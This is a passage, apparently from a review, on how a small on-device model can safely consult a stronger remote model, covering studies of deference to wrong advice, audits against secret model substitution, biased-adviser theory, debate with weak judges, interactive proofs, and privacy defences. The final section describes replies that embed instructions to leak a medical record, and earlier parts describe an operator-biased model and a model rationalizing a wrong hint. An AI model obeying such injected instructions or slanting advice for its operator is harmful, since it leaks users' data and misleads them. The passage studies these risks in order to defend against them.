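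A model that can check an answer may still not use the result of the check. Kawada and Kellis tested twelve open models (the sizes they report range from 3 to 70 billion parameters) on puzzles that ask for true-or-false values meeting a list of conditions. They gave the models values that broke at least one condition, presented as either a tool's output or a user's statement, and asked for a solution. Every model adopted the faulty values in at least 93% of trials.

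Kawada and Kellis then asked the models to judge the same values as a separate task, with room to work through the conditions. Eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of them. Yet the models used the faulty values they rejected as their answers 93% to 100% of the time when solving the puzzle. Qwen3-32B used every faulty set, even though it rejected all of them in the judging task.

This is a good reason to make checking a separate step and have ordinary software discard any reply that fails. The model also needs room to write out its working during the check. When the models had to judge a whole set of values in one word, ten of the twelve did no better than chance at telling good sets from bad ones. Writing more working while answering can also help, although few models did so. On science problems, Gemma-4-31B adopted 45% of wrong suggestions when it wrote the least working and 21% when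 it wrote the most.

### Accepting wrong advice

Several recent experiments present advice as coming from an expert and measure what happens when the advice is wrong. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, a second message said that another assistant disagreed. The message gave no reasons, and in some trials it described the assistant as a specialist in the subject.

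GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers when a specialist disagreed with it, and 10.0% when the assistant that disagreed had no label. Disagreement from the specialist lowered the accuracy of all five models, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

Tang and Lin explain the losses with a simple rule. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the share of right answers that the model changes, and b the share of wrong answers that it changes. Changing answers gains (1 − a)b and loses ah, so it raises accuracy only if

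b / h > a / (1 − a)

To improve by revising its answers, a model that starts at 60% accuracy has to change wrong answers more than 1.5 times as often as right ones, and a model that starts at 90% more than nine times as often. The two small open models, with seven and eight billion parameters, came within about 20% of the ratio they needed. The three commercial models would have had to be three to five times more selective.

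A useful remote model would cause much smaller losses than these, because it would mostly contradict wrong answers. The assistant in the experiment always contradicted the first answer, so it was wrong whenever the model had been right.

In one version of the test, where the specialist also gave a short argument, GPT-4o-mini was right 91.8% of the time at first. It then changed 27.7% of its right answers and 70.0% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 19.7 points. If it reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 95% of the time, with errors independent of its own, its accuracy would rise by about four points (0.082 × 0.95 × 0.70 gained minus 0.918 × 0.05 × 0.277 lost). The experiment therefore measures how easily a model changes its answers in response to advice, and the harm depends on how often the adviser is wrong.

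The specialist label's effect still matters because the label adds no evidence about the particular question. When both kinds of assistant gave exactly the same argument, the label made three commercial models change their answers 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often. For four newer models, the combined effect was only 2.0 points. In a separate test without arguments, one of those newer models, GPT-5.6-terra, lost 8.8 points of accuracy when a specialist disagreed, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever changed its answer.

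Very small models may be easier to sway. *EffGen* (2026) describes models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters that readily accepted retrieved text contradicting their own correct answers, while models with 14 to 32 billion kept theirs more often. The paper supports this only with individual examples. In one, a 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly said that luster is the mineral property you can judge by sight, then abandoned that answer.

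A model that defers to a wrong answer may also explain it convincingly. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a medical case in which a wrong hint from an authority led a model to change the definition of a telltale clinical sign to make the wrong answer seem to fit. If the local model on the patient's phone did this, its explanation would hide the conflict between the larger model's reply and the information the local model had before it asked.

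### Rejecting right advice

A local model can also give too little weight to a reply, especially if it knows that another language model wrote it. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models how friends, human experts or other language models had answered a question. Those answers were right half the time, whatever the label. On a reading test, the models matched a wrong answer from nine experts 36.5% of the time, but a wrong answer from nine language models only 16.0% of the time. Without any advice, they got 10% to 12% of the questions wrong, so the language models' answers had little influence. That did no harm here, since the answers were no better than chance, but the same reluctance would lose most of the benefit of consulting a remote model that is right 90% of the time.

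The developer's name can also affect whether a model accepts another model's answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) had twelve open models answer questions after seeing seven other participants give the same wrong answer. Without labels, the models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time. When the others were labeled as GPT models and the tested model belonged to a different family, the rate fell to 6.9%.

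The models resisted wrong answers, but they also failed to benefit from right ones. Soffer and colleagues added a participant who gave the correct answer. When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group and the correct participant to another, the model followed the majority 21.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% without the correct participant. These figures average over several kinds of group, including arbitrary ones called Blue and Green. A local model might show the same bias when it consults a remote model from another company, although the experiment didn't test a single adviser described as stronger.

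Telling models who the expert is doesn't guarantee that they will use the expert's answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of the expert's performance even with that information, because they tended to compromise between opinions. Compromise isn't possible on a yes-or-no question, but it is on the patient's schedule. If the local model scheduled the drugs together and the larger model's reply put them four hours apart, the result could be a useless two-hour gap.

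### Adjusting how far the local model defers

The wording around a reply changes how much a model relies on it. When Tang and Lin added a warning that the expert might be wrong, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.4% of its answers instead of 7.8%. In the arithmetic experiments, a wrong number was less persuasive when the user said "I believe" it was the answer than when the user attributed it to a calculator. A phone could therefore describe a reply to a heavily redacted question as less reliable than a reply to a complete one. It would have to measure the effect on its own local model, because a warning that makes the model ignore nearly every disagreement is too strong for a source that is right 70% of the time.

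Tang and Lin also tried instructing models to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change. When the other assistant gave no argument, this cut the number of right answers that three commercial models abandoned from 171 to 76. It helped much less when the other assistant gave an argument. The instruction suits questions whose evidence is already on the device, so it makes little sense for the patient, whose phone consults the larger model because it lacks the evidence.

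Reasoning before answering has had mixed results. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, it cut the rate at which models adopted a wrong majority's answer from 13.3% to 6.7%. But *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length were about as vulnerable to wrong endorsements from experts as other models.

A remote model's record would be the best guide to how far to trust it. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) trained models with as few as four billion parameters to identify the most reliable of several advisers from their past answers. Accuracy dropped sharply when that adviser began to give wrong answers, although the models still rejected some of those answers. A good record can therefore mislead a small model if the operator replaces the remote model with a worse one.

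A phone also has trouble compiling such a record because it rarely learns the right answer afterwards. It could count how often the remote model agreed with the local one. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) builds trust this way, using simulated histories in which advisers agreed with the tested model at different rates. But a remote model would then score better for repeating the local model's mistakes than for correcting them. Replies that the device can test, such as programs and solutions to equations, would give a fairer record, but a remote model that writes reliable programs may still be wrong about drugs.

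## When the stronger model or its operator has other interests

So far, the remote model's mistakes have been unintentional, but an operator can also profit from a reply that serves the user badly. If it trains on its customers' text, it benefits from longer and more revealing questions. If it charges per call, it earns more when its first reply leaves something out and the phone has to send another query. If it earns commission on loans, it earns more when the tenant borrows the 640 euros than when she asks her landlord for instalments. Any operator also saves money by answering with a cheaper model than the one its customers pay for.

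These interests can affect a reply through the model's training or through hidden instructions that the operator adds to each question. They matter most where cheating is hard to detect, because the operator then risks little damage to its reputation.

### Paying for one model and getting another

Most services return only text, so the customer can't see which model wrote it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider might exploit this. The provider could use a smaller model, or a *quantized* copy of the promised one, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. It could do this for only some requests, and recognise well-known test questions and answer those with the genuine model.

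Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantized copy, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and about 80% accurate with larger and smaller models of one series. Asking the model for its name is also unreliable, because a hidden instruction can make it give a different name.

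A test from October 2026, *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026), detects partial substitution from text alone. It works as follows:

1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and collects the replies.
2. The auditor runs the promised model on its own machine and calculates how improbable that model finds each reply. The score z is the difference from what the model would expect of its own text, in standard deviations.
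3. The auditor adjusts one setting, the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choices are, until the scores average about zero.
4. The auditor counts the replies with z above 3 and flags the service if there are more than an honest provider would produce.

The third step adjusts for differences in settings between honest providers running the same model. Those differences shift all the replies together, whereas a substitute model adds individual replies that still look odd after the adjustment.

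Across 26 honest services, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When the researchers replaced 10% of the replies with another model's, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and request settings. In one of the other three, which used ordinary user settings and the previous release of the same model as the substitute, the test caught a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. The researchers staged the substitutions, so the results don't show how often real providers cheat.

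*API-TAIL* needs a copy of the promised model, which rules out closed models such as GPT and Claude. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers both by comparing a reseller's replies with those of a reference service. That works only if the auditor trusts the reference, so it can't detect when a developer has quietly changed its own model.

Audits of this kind don't expose the user's private data, because the prompts can be public, and one organisation could run them for everybody. They are less informative about any particular question. If the promised model is right 90% of the time and the substitute 70%, replacing one reply in ten at random lowers accuracy only to 88%. But a provider could use the substitute for medical questions alone, and an audit with general prompts might miss this even though patients asking those questions got the worse model every time.

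Even a perfect audit, like attestation, shows only which model answered. The genuine model can still recommend the operator's loans.

### What a biased adviser can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses advice from someone who knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different. Suppose a phone asks an operator how much paid help a task needs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the operator knows the true amount, ω, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. The phone's ideal purchase is exactly ω, and the operator's is ω + 0.1. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual purchase and its ideal.

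The operator can't credibly give an exact figure. If the phone believed it, the operator would add 0.1. If the phone then subtracted 0.1, the operator would add 0.2, and so on. But a vaguer message can be credible. Suppose there are only two messages, "below t" and "above t". The phone responds to each by buying the average amount in that range, which is t/2 for the first and (1 + t)/2 for the second. For honesty to pay, the operator must be indifferent between the messages when the true amount is exactly t. Its ideal purchase is then t + 0.1, so this must lie halfway between the two purchases:

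t + 0.1 = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = t/2 + 0.25

This gives t = 0.3. The phone buys 0.15 when told "below 0.3" and 0.65 when told "above 0.3". If the true amount is 0.3, the operator wants the phone to buy 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either purchase. The operator prefers the smaller purchase if the true amount is lower and the larger one if it is higher, so it never gains by lying.

Three messages are impossible. The same condition at each boundary makes every range longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three ranges would have lengths ℓ, ℓ + 0.4 and ℓ + 0.8, which add up to 1 only if ℓ is negative. Up to seven messages are possible with a bias of 0.01, but at 0.25 or more the operator can't credibly convey any information.

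Two vague messages still cut the phone's expected squared error by 63%, from 0.083 to 0.031. The operator also does better than it would if the phone ignored the messages.

How much of this carries over to language models depends on whether its assumptions hold. In *Lecture 4*, notes for an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) assumes that the adviser can't commit in advance to a way of reporting and that the listener can't verify the message. The second assumption fails when the reply is a program that the phone can test, but it largely holds for the patient's question.

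The theory also assumes that the adviser pursues its own payoff strategically, and current models mostly don't. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the true amount, a bias and the payoff rule. The models typically reported the truth plus their bias, so if the true amount was 0.50 and the bias 0.12, they would report 0.62. On a scale where 1 means the message reveals everything, they averaged 0.82 at that bias, excluding one model that often broke the format. The theory predicts at most 0.18. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

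A phone that knows the bias can therefore subtract it, but a real phone doesn't know what commission the operator earns. The experiment also stated the bias in the prompt, whereas an operator could train its model to favor the operator more subtly. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges the theory predicts, the four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, so these models can be strategically vague if prompted towards it.

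The basic theory deals with a single quantity, but real advice usually covers several. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products who wants a sale but doesn't care which one the buyer picks. The seller can credibly say which is better, and with values drawn at random this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A phone can likewise ask for comparisons in which the operator has no stake. If two lenders pay the operator the same commission, the phone can reasonably ask which is cheaper, but not whether its user should borrow at all, because the operator earns the commission only if she borrows.

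### Debate in front of a weak judge

A phone could also consult a second strong model to challenge the first. In *debate*, two such models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. Ideally, each debater exposes the other's false claims, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

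| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Making the single adviser more persuasive lowered the accuracy of the language-model judge, while making both debaters more persuasive raised it. This matters for delegation because a phone that consults one remote model is normally in the same position as the judge with a single adviser.

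However, these debaters had evidence that the judge lacked, and much of the benefit may have come from the quotations. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tried weak judges on mathematics, coding, logic and tasks with images. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains from debate over a single adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) adds that when the debaters had no extra information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

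Elasky and colleagues then ran their own test on programming and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was right. The critic helped in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that counts right and wrong solutions equally. It didn't help Qwen3-4B, the only judge small enough for a phone. In that pairing, the critic was barely better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and its presence seems to have made the judge less likely to work through solutions itself. In a sample of the judge's correct verdicts, it did so in 61% to 67% of cases without a critic and 25% to 53% with one.

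Carro and colleagues found worse results for small models. They used debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. The debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser didn't help them. None of the three open models, which had four to eight billion parameters, improved significantly, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about chance level.

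Other evidence is more favorable to small judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter judge was more stable under debate than with a single adviser, which swayed it equally whether the adviser was strong or weak. The advisers can also work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that this approach beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judges but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones. This approach seems risky when both advisers benefit from the same wrong answer, since they have no reason to disagree about it.

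These tests suggest that a phone shouldn't judge a debate by itself. It could show the two arguments to its owner instead, since the debates helped people but not small models.

Debate also increases disclosure. If the debaters belong to different companies, two operators receive the rewritten question. If they belong to the same company, no new operator sees it, but both debaters may share that company's interests. Repeating the experiment with the stories would disclose even more, because the local model would have to send both debaters the private document. A simpler version keeps only the critic's first message, which provided nearly all the benefit in the tests by Elasky and colleagues. The second operator then gets one question and the first operator's reply.

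The arguments sometimes reveal what a question left out. If one debater objects that the patient's two drugs aren't safe together for people with poor kidney function, the phone can check his record without telling either debater what it finds.

### Proofs that a weak verifier can check

A weak device can check some claims without a second adviser. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier of a claim through a series of questions and answers. An honest prover can convince the verifier if the claim is true, while a dishonest prover will almost always fail if it is false. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) builds on a 2008 construction by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum that keeps the honest prover's work manageable and requires little more of the verifier's time than reading the input. This construction protects the verifier even against a dishonest prover with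 unlimited computing power.

In a small example of such a check, an operator claims that f(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy adds up to 9 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The operator adds up the two values of y and sends the result as a formula in x, which is 7x + 1. The phone puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 8 = 9, as claimed.
2. The phone picks a random x, say 5, for which the formula gives 36. The operator must now send f(5, y), which is 10 + 16y. The phone puts in y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 10 + 26 = 36.
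3. The phone picks a random y, say 3, for which the second formula gives 58. It calculates f(5, 3) itself and also gets 58.

An operator that claimed a total of 10 would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false formula almost certainly gives a wrong value at a random x. The operator must then send another false formula to support that value, and the phone's own calculation exposes it at the end. The phone saves nothing with four cases, but with 30 variables there are more than a billion cases, and the phone needs just 30 rounds and one calculation of f.

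Such proofs work for claims with an exact mathematical definition, which "These two drugs are safe together" lacks. An operator could use one to prove that it ran the promised model, although Cai and colleagues note that cryptographic proofs of this kind are still very slow for large models. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses the exchange between prover and verifier with ordinary language models, but acknowledges that the formal guarantees don't transfer.

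In a standard interactive proof, the phone's random choices reveal nothing about its owner, but the operator has to know the statement it is proving, including the numbers in it. The proof therefore protects the user from a false answer but does not keep the user's data private.

### Replies that ask for more

The remote model's reply can cause a leak, because it may contain text that reads like an instruction, such as a request to include the full medical record next time. A language model receives its owner's request and the remote reply as one stretch of text, and a weak model may follow whichever part sounds most like an order. The instruction doesn't have to come from the operator, since a remote model that searches the web can pass on text from a page.

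A plain question may work just as well. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) studied people talking to chatbots built to collect personal data. Some chatbots bluntly asked "Where do you live?" and then requested the specific city or area, and participants found them intrusive. Another kind tied its questions to the person's own concern, and the study found no complaints that it was too direct. Good clarifying questions also relate to the user's concern, and a phone can't refuse them all because the remote model sometimes does need more context.

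Software agents, like people, can disclose too much when asked for information. *GapLeak* (2026) examines agents that fill in web forms from documents the user has provided. When a form asks for something those documents lack, an agent may search other private sources that the user never authorised, and it may also reveal facts about relatives or travelling companions. The patient's phone could do the same if a reply from the larger model asked for "all current medicines" and the phone had access to his whole record.

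An agent can also disclose a fact without stating it. *AgentTell* (2026) considers an agent that reads a private fact about its user, such as a job title, and then looks for relevant material on another website. That site's operator can infer the fact from the pages the agent requests. If a reply contained a link for each of 300 drugs, the agent would reveal the patient's drug by opening the link for it. Nine yes-or-no questions would also identify the drug, because nine answers can distinguish 512 possibilities.

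The first defence is to treat replies as data. *Loyal Agents* (2026) does this in its test for a model that plays the outside party, by marking the message it reads as untrusted and telling the model never to follow instructions inside it. This label is still only an instruction, which a small model may ignore. Limiting what a reply can trigger is safer. Ordinary software can reject any reply that isn't in the expected format, such as a table or a program, and run the program without network access. The component that reads the reply can run without permission to send messages, open links or fetch more private files.

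The second defence is to put every follow-up through the same privacy check as the first question. *Loyal Agents* suggests a useful form for the check, in which a model playing the outside party receives only the outgoing message and lists any private information it could recover and use against the user. On a phone, the checker would also need the earlier messages, or it would approve all nine yes-or-no answers.

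A need-to-know check is weak here because the operator can influence what appears necessary. If the remote model replies that it needs the patient's full list of medicines, a local model that accepts this will classify the whole list as essential. The phone should therefore judge necessity from its owner's original request rather than from the reply. If the remote model keeps requesting the list, the phone can instead ask it for every medicine that interacts with the new one, or leave the decision to the patient.
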